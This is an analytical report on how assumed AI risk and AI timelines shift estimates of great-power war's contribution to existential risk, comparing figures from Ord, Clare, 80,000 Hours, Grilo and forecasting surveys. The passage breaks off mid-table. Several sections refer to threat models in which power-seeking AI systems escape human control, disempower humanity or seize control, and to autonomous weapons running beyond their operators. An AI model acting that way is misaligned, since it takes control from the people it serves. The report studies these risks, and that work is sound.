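# How assumptions about AI risk and AI timelines change estimates of war's contribution to existential risk

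## What an estimate of war's contribution measures, and where AI enters it

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers usually estimate it separately for each cause, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Great-power war, meaning direct fighting between the world's strongest states, such as the United States, China and Russia, is hard to include in such a list because it could kill on an enormous scale and also make most of the other dangers worse. Some researchers therefore treat it separately and estimate how many percentage points lower existential risk would be if such a war could not happen. That difference is war's contribution to existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put it at a little under two percentage points over a century, and more than half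 of that may depend on AI.

### Terms

Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists the forms of existential catastrophe that Ord recognises: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Many disasters fall short of this, such as the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europeans but did not end European society. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds no uniform usage of the term, so two estimates may differ only because they cover different outcomes.

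A risk factor raises existential risk by making other dangers worse, whether or not it could cause the catastrophe itself. In the 2018 talk *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse compared great-power conflict with tobacco. Smoking kills through lung cancer and other diseases, and conflict could likewise lead to extinction through several routes, or channels. One is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and mass starvation follows. Another is a loss of caution in AI development.

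Rivalry is hostility and competition between great powers short of direct fighting. The Cold War is the standard example. According to *Great power conflict*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from 300 in 1950 to more than 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons for decades after signing the treaty that banned them. American and Soviet forces never fought each other directly during that time. Tse agreed with an interviewer's suggestion that most of the danger lies in rivalry and escalation rather than open war.

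Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating most research. AI risk is the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe, which Ord puts at 1 in 10 over a century. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date was 2038 and that he would not rule out arrival within nine months. His definition was demanding, requiring systems able to take over the world and science moving twice as fast as before. Racing means developing AI faster and with less care because a rival might get there first.

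### Ord's estimate

Ord published his figures in *The Precipice* in 2020 and explained them that March in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. To isolate war's contribution, he imagines making great-power war impossible for the century. He thinks this would remove something like a tenth of the total risk, which is 1 in 60, or 1.67 percentage points.

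Ord mentions two reasons in passing, that states would cooperate more and that they would build fewer weapons. Both apply even if no war would have taken place. He refers to the present threat of great-power war, and he mentions the Cold War as an example, without direct fighting, of what the button would abolish. His 1.67 points therefore include some harm from rivalry, namely what states do because they fear a war that may never happen.

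A guarantee of peace between states would not end competition driven by motives unrelated to war. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord described racing between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and then between Microsoft and Google, and worried that it would push them into riskier releases. This rivalry is commercial and would have continued under such a guarantee, so it belongs to AI risk but not to war's contribution.

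AI is the largest single item in Ord's total, at 1 in 10. He gets this figure from a 50% chance that someone creates AI more intelligent than humanity within the century and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if that happens.

50% × 20% = 10%

The 50% agrees with surveys of AI researchers and of the public. The 20% is less well supported, since it rests largely on Ord's observation that the people trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. The calculation covers loss of control, and Ord says that an AI that took control might not want to kill everyone. An estimate of extinction alone would therefore need a lower number here, which would also reduce war's estimated contribution through AI.

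Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, observed that the importance of climate change as a risk factor depends heavily on the size of the dangers it worsens. Ord agreed, and suggested that the strain of a warming climate might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. The same reasoning applies to war. Cutting a 10% risk by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point, while cutting Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war by a tenth lowers it by only one hundredth of a point. Even if great-power war were behind all of his nuclear risk, that would account for only 0.1 of the 1.67 points in his estimate for war. On Ord's numbers, then, nearly all of war's contribution has to come through technologies other than nuclear weapons.

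### Dividing the estimate between AI and everything else

Ord does not publish a breakdown of the 1.67 points. The simplest way to construct one is to assume that the button would shrink every danger by a tenth.

| | Existential risk over the century | Part that disappears without great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.0% | 1.0 points |
| Everything else | 6.67% | 0.67 points |
| Total | 16.67% | 1.67 points |

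If AI poses no existential risk, the first row becomes zero and war's contribution falls from 1.67 to 0.67 percentage points, a 60% drop. The remainder, about 1 in 150, is still several times Ord's total estimate of existential risk from nuclear war. Someone who sees no existential risk from AI but accepts the rest of Ord's numbers therefore has no reason to ignore great-power war.

The 60% is approximate even if one accepts Ord's figures. Ord gives 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers from human activity that nobody has foreseen, 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. With AI, these add up to about 19%, which is more than his total of 1 in 6. Ord rounded the entries, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not intend them to add up exactly. AI's share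 of 19% is 53%, so the figures support only the claim that AI accounts for somewhat more than half of the total risk.

A bigger worry is the assumption that the button cuts every risk by the same proportion, which nothing in Ord's reasoning requires. If it removed only 5% of AI risk, because companies would race in peacetime anyway, but 17.5% of all other risk, the reduction would be 0.5 percentage points from AI and 1.17 from everything else, or 1.67 in total. If it instead removed 15% of AI risk, because fear of a military rival pushes governments to accept unsafe systems, and only 2.5% of other risk, the reductions would be 1.5 and 0.17 points, which also total 1.67. AI's share of the reduction is 30% in the first case and 90% in the second, and both fit what Ord published.

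Ord argues that the people who go ahead with a dangerous system will tend to be those who think the danger is small. He names military pressure among the forces driving them, but also economic and social pressure, which can exist without war. If the chance of smarter-than-human AI stays at Ord's 50%, lowering AI risk by one percentage point means lowering the chance of losing control from 20% to 18%. Evidence about how people build AI can help show whether a secure peace would reduce the risk that much.

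### The steps of an estimate

Ord's calculation is simple enough to do mentally, but it involves all the choices that someone doing a longer calculation would have to make explicit. These choices come in the following order.

1. Fix the outcome and the horizon. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for the chance that war seriously damages the long-term future this century. Ord's 1.67 points fall inside the range, but the two do not measure the same thing. The 80,000 Hours figure covers only catastrophes that a war causes directly. It leaves out, for instance, the possibility that conflict wrecks international coordination and someone then releases a dangerous AI system by mistake.

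2. Choose the AI inputs, which are an AI risk and a timeline. Ord's sum needed only the chance of arrival at some point in the century. A full timeline does more work, since a war in 2060 cannot make the builders of a 2038 system less careful. The two inputs also have to fit each other. A median of 2038 implies a chance of arrival by 2120 well above 50%. If that chance were 90% and the 20% stayed put, AI risk would be 18%. Ord has not published that revision; in 2024 he said that none of his figures had moved far.

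3. Estimate each channel. This takes two numbers per danger: how large the danger is, and what fraction of it would vanish if great-power war could not happen.

4. Combine the channels, watching for overlap. Ord points out that the contributions of different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. War and climate change may both do harm by straining international cooperation, and whoever had already removed one would gain less from removing the other.

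5. Vary the inputs. Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought even this too confident for such a subject, and suspected that for some dangers the order of magnitude remains in doubt.

Scenarios that require two disasters also tend to fail at the fourth step. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Ord says he has had trouble getting a substantial risk from such combinations unless something links the two events. The case for war as a large risk factor depends on such links, in which the fear of war changes how people handle the other dangers, often long before any fighting.

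### Size and share

People who say that war matters mostly because of AI may mean either of two things. They may mean that war's contribution is large only if AI is dangerous, which is a claim about size. Or they may mean that most of war's contribution, whatever its size, runs through AI, which is a claim about share. A short formula keeps them apart:

war's contribution = (a × AI risk) + (b × all other existential risk)

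Here *a* is the fraction of AI risk that would vanish without great-power war, and *b* is the same fraction for everything else. The whole right-hand side is the size. The first bracket divided by the whole is AI's share. With *a* and *b* both at one tenth and the other dangers at 6.67%, different values of AI risk give these results:

| AI risk | War's contribution | Share through AI |
|---|---|---|
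| 0% | 0.67 points | 0% |
| 2% | 0.87 points | 23% |
| 10% | 1.67 points | 60% |
| 30% | 3.67 points | 82% |

The sums ignore overlap between dangers, which makes the last row a little too high.

Lowering AI risk from Ord's 10% to 2%, as in the 2% row, cuts war's total contribution nearly in half and turns AI from the main channel into a minor one. Ord told his interviewers that a 2% risk would not be very different from his own 10%, and that the actions to take would be much the same. That may be right for someone deciding whether AI deserves attention at all, but it doesn't hold for estimating war's contribution.

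The size of war's contribution can also change while AI's share of it stays the same. An optimist who thinks every danger on Ord's list is ten times smaller than he does will get a contribution of about 0.17 percentage points and, with the same *a* and *b*, a share of 60%. That person agrees with Ord that war matters mostly through AI but thinks it adds much less risk. A funder choosing between peace work and something else needs to know the size. Someone who has already decided to work on great-power relations, and is choosing whether to focus on AI or on nuclear and biological weapons, will care more about the share.

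AI's share is the more fragile of the two because it depends on how analysts classify risks as well as on what they believe. Aird could not tell exactly what Ord's entry for "unaligned" AI covers. It clearly includes a system that seizes control for its own ends, but it may or may not include one that faithfully serves a power-hungry ruler, or one that unsettles nuclear strategy without seeking anything for itself. If a system of this last kind led a government to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, and a nuclear war followed, one analyst could count the catastrophe under AI and another under nuclear weapons. Provided neither counted it twice, they would report the same contribution from war but different shares for AI.

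## What published estimates assume about AI

Ord's calculation lists AI risk separately, so anyone who disagrees with his figure can change it and recalculate. Other estimates of the danger from war often don't, which makes their assumptions about AI harder to find. One way to look for them is to suppose that AI risk doubles and check which step of the estimate would change. Doubling Ord's 10% AI risk raises war's contribution from 1.67 to 2.67 percentage points, as long as war still accounts for a tenth of every risk. In some other published estimates, the same change would affect an unknown part of the answer or none of it.

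### Clare's 2022 model

In 2022 Stephen Clare published a model of how conflict among the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to an existential catastrophe. He had done most of the work at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, and had spoken to about 20 experts. His routes to catastrophe fall into three groups:

1. Tension between great powers makes other dangers worse, even without fighting.
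2. A war causes the catastrophe directly, through nuclear weapons or through weapons that do not exist yet.
3. Humanity survives the war but suffers a catastrophe afterwards, because the victor imposes its values permanently or because a second disaster hits a weakened civilisation.

Clare broke the routes into steps, gave each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities. For future weapons he did this twice, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without one.

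| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | More than 50% | More than 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Their deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

War makes deployment much more likely in this model. It also makes deployment somewhat more dangerous, because armies would probably use the weapons on a larger scale. Clare had accidents in mind, such as a weapon that behaves differently on the battlefield than it did in tests, or a losing army that gambles on an untested system. He did not expect a government to try to kill everyone, including its own citizens.

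The lowest values in the war column multiply to 0.075%, and the highest multiply to 17.5% if invention is certain. Clare put the chance of a serious great-power war by 2100 at about 35%. His total for existential catastrophe by that year was 1% to 2%, and more than 99% of it came from future weapons.

The other routes add so little because each needs either one very unlikely event or several fairly unlikely ones in a row. Clare gave a totalitarian victor a 1% chance of taking over the world after a war, and a 1% chance of making that rule permanent. Multiplying these two chances by the 35% chance of a war gives a risk of 0.0035%, well under a hundredth of the total.

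### What "future weapons" covers

Clare did not separate AI from other new weapons, so the 99% doesn't strongly support the claim that war matters mostly through AI. The candidates he collected from military researchers include AI and autonomous weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology, directed-energy weapons and antimatter. He had no clear view about which deserved the most attention, and he called AI's share of the risk from great-power conflict a key question for the field.

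Two people could accept Clare's total of 1.2% but attribute different shares of it to AI. If AI then turned out to be harmless, someone who had attributed four-fifths of the risk to AI would be left with about 0.24%, while someone who had attributed a fifth would be left with about 0.96%. If AI risk doubled, the last row of Clare's table would have to rise, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate by how much.

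The steps also leave out some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, because they describe a military technology that someone invents and then deploys. They cover autonomous weapons that escape their operators' control, but not a company losing control of a system designed for scientific research, which Ord's 10% would include. The 99% is therefore a share for new military technology, and AI's share in Ord's sense could be far lower.

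Clare gave no AI timeline, though his remarks on economic growth suggest one. He put roughly 60% on a future in which the United States, China and India each grow by an average of 1% to 8% a year until 2100. The other 40% covered everything else, including collapse, stagnation and an extraordinary boom driven by transformative AI. Someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 might well give the boom a higher probability. Clare also thought in 2022 that military AI was not yet an arms race, because it made up so little of military budgets. He cited an estimate that put US spending on it in 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7% of defence spending.

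### Rivalry and peacetime accidents

The total leaves out tension without war, the first group on Clare's list. He thought tension could make states less willing to cooperate against shared dangers and speed up the development of risky weapons. But tense states might also build better defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere. Clare was too uncertain about the net effect to put a number on it, so the calculation doesn't account for governments relaxing their safety rules because they fear a rival.

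Clare's total of 1% to 2% still includes some peacetime risk. Clare describes it as the risk due to great-power war, but also as the combined probability of the risks that such a war would affect. Those risks include disasters with new weapons that could happen even in a century without a great-power war.

An example with values from within his ranges illustrates the difference. Suppose there is a 75% chance that someone invents the new weapons. Suppose also that without a war, the chance of deployment is 15% and the chance that deployment ends in catastrophe is 4%, while with a war these chances are 50% and 7%.

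without a war: 75% × 15% × 4% = 0.45%

with a war: 75% × 50% × 7% = 2.6%

Weighting these risks by a 65% chance of peace and a 35% chance of war gives about 1.2%, in line with Clare's total. Making war impossible would lower the risk to 0.45%, a reduction of about 0.75 percentage points. On these numbers, war's contribution is only about 60% of the published figure.

Clare noted that his result fits well with Ord's. This agreement supports each estimate less than it seems to, because the two estimates cover different things. Ord's 1.67 points include the effects of states' fear of war, most of which Clare left out. Clare's total includes accidents that could happen even in a secure peace. If both had measured war's contribution in the same way, their answers might have been further apart.

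Clare treated his numbers as tentative and expected further research to change some of them by a factor of ten. Several of the academics he spoke to disliked the whole approach, partly because it probably misses feedback, such as new weapons making states more afraid of each other and so changing the odds of war. That criticism applies especially to AI, since a rival's lead in AI may itself make a government fear war.

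### How 80,000 Hours arrives at its low figure

Clare later used other methods in his 80,000 Hours profile of great-power conflict. He starts with a range of 0.025% to 1% for extinction and doubles both ends to get 0.05% to 2% for serious damage to the long-term future. He doubles them because he guesses that wars too small to cause extinction add about the same amount of risk by changing which countries and values shape the future.

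The 0.025% is the sum of the risks from five channels: conventional war, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and other future technologies. Only the nuclear figure has a calculation behind it. 80,000 Hours' separate profile *Nuclear weapons* puts existential risk from these weapons at around 0.01% over the next hundred years. Clare guesses that perhaps half of this, or 0.005%, comes from a major conflict, and assumes that each of the other four channels contributes about the same.

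5 × 0.005% = 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000

The figure for AI is a copy of the nuclear figure. Clare says that biological weapons are probably about as dangerous as nuclear ones, possibly more so, but for AI he says only that its interaction with conflict deserves consideration. Doubling AI risk would not change the total unless the reader also changed the AI figure. Raising that figure to 0.5% would bring the total to 0.52%, about twenty times the original.

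Treating the channels as equal also affects the advice that 80,000 Hours gives. Clare guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a catastrophe from biotechnology. But less tension would reduce five risks at once. He concludes that specific risks are usually the better choice, unless a person would be at least two or three times more effective at working on war. Dividing ten by five explains the "two", but the division makes sense only if the five channels are of similar size.

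### Why 0.005% is compatible with an AI risk of 10%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems and the systems will permanently disempower humanity. He raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. The higher estimate is more than 2,000 times the 0.005%.

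Both numbers can be right because they are estimates of different risks. Carlsmith's scenarios do not require a war, while the 0.005% is the chance that a great-power war leads directly to extinction through AI, for example because autonomous weapons escalate the fighting faster than people can stop it. Even someone who thinks AI is very likely to be dangerous could think this sequence of events is very unlikely.

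On the simplest reading of Ord's estimate, war accounts for one percentage point of AI risk, 200 times the figure in the 80,000 Hours sum. Almost all of that percentage point would come from cases where governments and companies took more risks in developing AI, or failed to agree on limits, because of a war that they feared or had already fought. 80,000 Hours says it leaves such cases out, which would explain the gap between the two figures.

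It would therefore be wrong to take 0.005% as war's whole contribution through AI. If AI risk is 10%, that would mean guaranteeing peace between the great powers lowers it only to 9.995%. Someone might believe this, perhaps because companies would race just as hard in a peaceful world, but Clare does not argue for it.

### Estimates based on past wars

The upper end of the 80,000 Hours range comes instead from a statistical curve that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to the number of soldiers killed in each war since 1816. Most of these wars were small and a few were enormous. The curve, a power law, extends this pattern to wars larger than any on record. It implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. With 50 wars in a century, the risk comes to about 1.5%.

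Clare thinks this is too high, because an extinction-level war would be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before it got that far. His own upper figure is 1%. His reasoning does not consider AI. Braumoeller's data begin with wars fought with cannons and horses, and include no wars involving weapons that could make decisions by themselves.

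80,000 Hours has added several warnings about advanced AI to the profile since Clare first published it in 2023, including one that AI could shift the balance of power in ways that make war more likely. The range of 0.05% to 2% hasn't changed. That may be reasonable because the range spans a factor of 40, but it suggests that views on AI have little influence on the estimate.

Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction?* also relies on the historical record but gives a much lower figure. Grilo fitted 111 kinds of curve, rather than one, to annual combatant deaths as a share of the world's population. The median annual extinction risk across the 100 that fitted best was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16 trillion. The mean was 0.132%, about twenty billion times higher, because a few of the curves give high risks while most give almost none. Grilo prefers the median because it limits the influence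 of a few extreme results. Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment that something closer to the mean is appropriate when nobody knows which curve is right.

That dispute does not depend on AI. Another commenter raised a more relevant objection, that one could use the same method to count deaths from traffic and factory accidents, observe that machines kill very few people each year, and conclude that AI cannot cause extinction. Vasco agreed that it would be a mistake to group advanced AI with cars, but considered past wars a much better guide to future wars than car accidents are to AI. He also argued that new ways of causing damage usually bring new ways of preventing it.

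If AI mainly makes existing armies somewhat faster and more accurate, the record of wars since 1816 remains relevant to the next great-power war. But if AI allows that war to run beyond human control, or enables weapons far deadlier than any that exist now, the record may be almost no help in estimating the worst outcomes. Vasco offers his figure as a starting point and accepts that weapon technology and the indirect effects of war could justify a much higher one. Anyone who uses his figure without adjusting it is assuming that future wars will resemble past ones, with or without AI.

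### Where to count harm that involves both war and AI

Clare objected that Vasco's figure was implausibly low, citing militaries' interest in AI among other things. Vasco answered that an astronomically low figure would make no sense for AI, but that he would count AI killing everyone as AI risk, not as a result of great-power war. Under that rule, a low estimate for war can never conflict with a high estimate for AI, because any catastrophe AI causes is counted as AI risk.

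Clare had estimated the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours thought this was too high because a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of humanity. Clare and Rani Martin responded with an analysis of how large wars can become. They found no technological reason why a war must stop short of extinction, and biological weapons and military AI were important to their case.

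Koehler then explained that the disagreement was partly about which question was being asked. 80,000 Hours has separate profiles for AI, biological and nuclear risks, so Koehler had been asking how much existential risk from conflict remains once those three are set aside. One of the AI profiles, *Loss of control*, covers AI systems that seek power and disempower humanity, and 80,000 Hours places it in its highest priority group. Koehler added that AI used as a weapon should perhaps count under great-power conflict, since the AI profile did not discuss it much.

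The reply to Koehler was that conventional war is hard to separate from war with autonomous weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Better relations between the United States and China, for example, would probably make both less likely. The leftover figure covers only the part of war that has no profile of its own, and diplomats cannot prevent that part alone, which is a good reason not to use the figure when judging work on peace.

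Setting AI aside helps an organisation add up dangers without counting any twice, but it can also leave gaps. If researchers who study war assume that their colleagues who study AI are covering its military uses, and those colleagues think mainly about systems that seek power for themselves, both groups may leave out autonomous weapons that run out of control during a war.

War's contribution does not depend on categories, so it does not have the problem. Four cases show how it differs from a count of direct harm alone.

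| Catastrophe | In the 80,000 Hours range? | Part of war's contribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons escalate a great-power war until nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A government that fears an attack deploys an unsafe AI system in peacetime | No | Yes, if it would otherwise have waited |
| A war ends cooperation on AI safety, and years later a company loses control of a system | No | Yes, if cooperation would have prevented it |
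| A company rushes out an unsafe system to beat a commercial competitor | No | No |

An analyst who already counts the first three under AI should not add them to total existential risk again. The conditions in the last column are difficult to assess because the analyst must judge what governments and companies would have done without the threat of war.

### The estimates side by side

The second and third cases in that table are also the hardest to quantify, so researchers often leave them out. A comment on *War between the US and China* makes this point. The analysis measured the harm from such a war in economic damage and lost years of healthy life. The commenter thought the war's biggest consequences were probably a greater chance that states develop and use military AI and other dangerous weapons, and the loss of institutions that might govern powerful technology. A count of deaths and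 economic losses includes neither. Readers should treat the size of omitted effects as unknown, not as zero.

McGuire and Ottinger's 2025 forecast in *Formosa* concerns a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They include the loss of cooperation on AI that might follow but leave out AI used in the fighting, roughly the reverse of what 80,000 Hours does. They also estimate the risk of a different outcome, a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. Most such catastrophes would leave billions of survivors, so their 7% AI risk and Ord's 10% measure different things.

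Published estimates state AI timelines even less often than they state AI risk. Ord's estimate of AI risk and McGuire and Ottinger's could each stay the same whether most of the danger falls in the 2030s or the 2080s, although war's contribution would probably differ.

In the table below, "indirect AI effects" are those in which war, or the fear of it, makes AI more dangerous without anyone using AI as a weapon.

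| Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | AI risk assumed | AI timeline assumed | Includes rivalry? | Includes indirect AI effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: 1.67 points | Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | 10% | 50% chance of arrival within the century | Yes, where it comes from fear of war | Yes |
| Clare's 2022 model: 1% to 2% | Existential catastrophe | To 2100 | No separate figure; AI is one of many new weapons | None | No, though it includes some peacetime accidents | No |
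| 80,000 Hours: 0.05% to 2% | Serious damage to the long-term future | This century | 0.005% at the low end, for direct harm through war only | None | No | No |
| Vasco: 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year | Human extinction | A single year in the near future | None | None | No | No |
| McGuire and Ottinger: about 1.5 points | Death of at least 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 7%, for the same outcome | None | Partly, as lost cooperation after an invasion of Taiwan | Partly, through lost cooperation |

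## Choosing an AI risk and a timeline, and asking whether war or AI comes first

Anyone making a new estimate of war's contribution to existential risk has to choose an AI risk and a timeline. Estimates of AI risk range from below 1% to 25%, and well-informed forecasters disagree about whether transformative AI is one year or several decades away. The timeline also determines how likely a war is to come early enough to change how people build AI.

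### AI risk

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. One question asked how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Another asked about extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These are the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 experts:

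| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters'. The choice of outcome matters almost as much, since the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%. Neither estimate quite matches AI risk as the term is used here, because the 12% includes disasters from which humanity would recover and the 3% leaves out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

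A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave, which asked about the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The experts surveyed in 2022 had said 5% by 2050. The two panels had different members, so the drop does not show that anyone changed their mind, but these results give no sign that experts have grown more alarmed as AI has improved.

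Some people building AI are far more worried. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given a 25% chance to what the Forecasting Research Institute describes as human extinction within the next few decades. Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% fall between Amodei's estimate and the panels'.

One way to choose among these groups is to compare their track records. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

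Someone can be right about how fast AI systems improve and wrong about whether people will keep control of them, so it doesn't follow that Amodei's 25% is the best figure for AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of the 2022 tournament, treats the link between the two kinds of judgement as an open question. Once the tournament's 2030 questions have answers, researchers can check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold systematically different views about long-term existential risk.

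The record on AI progress does give a reason to move some of the superforecasters' risk to earlier dates. About two-thirds of their 2.13% risk for the century falls after 2050. If they put it there because they expected slow progress, faster progress would move much of it earlier without necessarily changing the total.

The next table applies the formula from the start of the report to four of these figures. In that formula, war accounts for a tenth of every risk, and risks other than AI total 6.67%.

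| AI risk | Source of the figure | War's contribution | Share through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 0.70 points | 5% |
| 3% | AI experts in 2022, extinction by 2100 | 0.97 points | 31% |
| 10% | Ord, existential catastrophe over a century | 1.67 points | 60% |
| 25% | Amodei, extinction within a few decades | 3.17 points | 79% |

The table gives only a rough idea of the spread because the four figures do not all measure the same outcome over the same period. The top row also combines the superforecasters' estimate for AI with Ord's estimates for everything else. Someone who puts AI risk that low may also put the risk from engineered pandemics lower than Ord does, which would make war's contribution smaller but the share of it that comes through AI larger. Where possible, all the risk estimates should come from the same people.

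### AI timelines

The shortest detailed timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members have revised their forecasts in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026 the group had a new model, which, with Eli Lifland's settings, gave dates of 2031 for AI automating coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

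Since then, the forecast dates have moved earlier. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed of the *AI 2027* scenario.

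The largest revision came in November 2026, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

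All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The second milestone is closer to this report's definition of transformative AI, although a system can be able to do the work for some time before the economy changes.

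Lifland and colleagues checked the date for the superhuman researcher with several simple extrapolations, most of which fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. These checks are not fully independent, because some rely on Anthropic's own reports about how much AI helps its staff, and the METR estimate influenced the forecasters more than anything else. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so a revision back towards later dates is quite possible.

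Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is a little more cautious about the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, contrasts him with Lifland, whose median was then around 2031. It explains that the two disagree less about how quickly AI will improve on standard tests than about what the tests reveal. Someone with Erdil's view can watch AI systems pass one test after another and still think they are far from doing most human work.

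The METR estimate is harder to dismiss on those grounds because it concerns the speed of AI research itself. A sceptic could still reply that faster research at one company may not soon transform the rest of the economy. A long timeline therefore remains defensible, but since November its defenders have needed to explain better why the acceleration will stall or fail to spread.

Ord's median of 2038, which he gave before the METR estimate, falls between these positions. Reasonable arrival times to test, counted from the end of 2026, are one year (near the AI Futures Project's current view), four years (Patel's date), 14 years (slightly later than Ord's median) and 34 years (a view like Erdil's).

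Taking the timeline and the AI risk from the same people also helps, because a forecaster's estimate of AI risk by 2050 already reflects when they expect AI to arrive. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel makes this easier. In its eighth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and in the ninth it answered the questions about catastrophe.

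### Whether war comes first

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. The profile first appeared in 2023, so this covers about 27 years. If the chance of a war is the same every year, and *r* is that chance, the probability of 27 years without a war is two-thirds:

(1 − *r*)²⁷ = 2/3, so *r* is about 1.5%

The chance that at least one war breaks out in the next *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The third column below gives this chance for each of the four arrival dates. The last column counts only wars that begin in the ten years before AI arrives, assuming that a war stops affecting AI development after a decade.

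| Years until transformative AI | Arrival | Chance that war comes first | Chance of a war recent enough to matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | End of 2027 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | End of 2030 | 6% | 6% |
| 14 | End of 2040 | 19% | 14% |
| 34 | End of 2060 | 40% | 14% |

These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. They show that the sooner AI arrives, the less time there is for a war to come first, and that the effect of a later arrival may level off. If a war's influence lasts ten years, someone who expects AI in 2060 has no more reason to worry about an earlier war than someone who expects it in 2040, because a war in the 2030s would no longer matter by 2060.

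The ten-year window is a guess. Estimates of how long a war over Taiwan would damage chip production range from 20 months to 15 years, and a war that destroyed the institutions for international cooperation could matter for longer. With a 20-month window, the last column would be about 2.5% for every arrival date except the first. A 15-year window would change the bottom two rows to 19% and 20%.

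The table shows a limit on how much of war's contribution can come from wars that shape AI development. Suppose the one percentage point of AI risk that the simplest breakdown of Ord's estimate attributes to war came entirely from wars fought before AI arrives. AI risk would then have to be 9% if no war came first, and high enough after a war to bring the average up to 10%.

| Chance of a war recent enough to matter | AI risk without such a war | AI risk after such a war |
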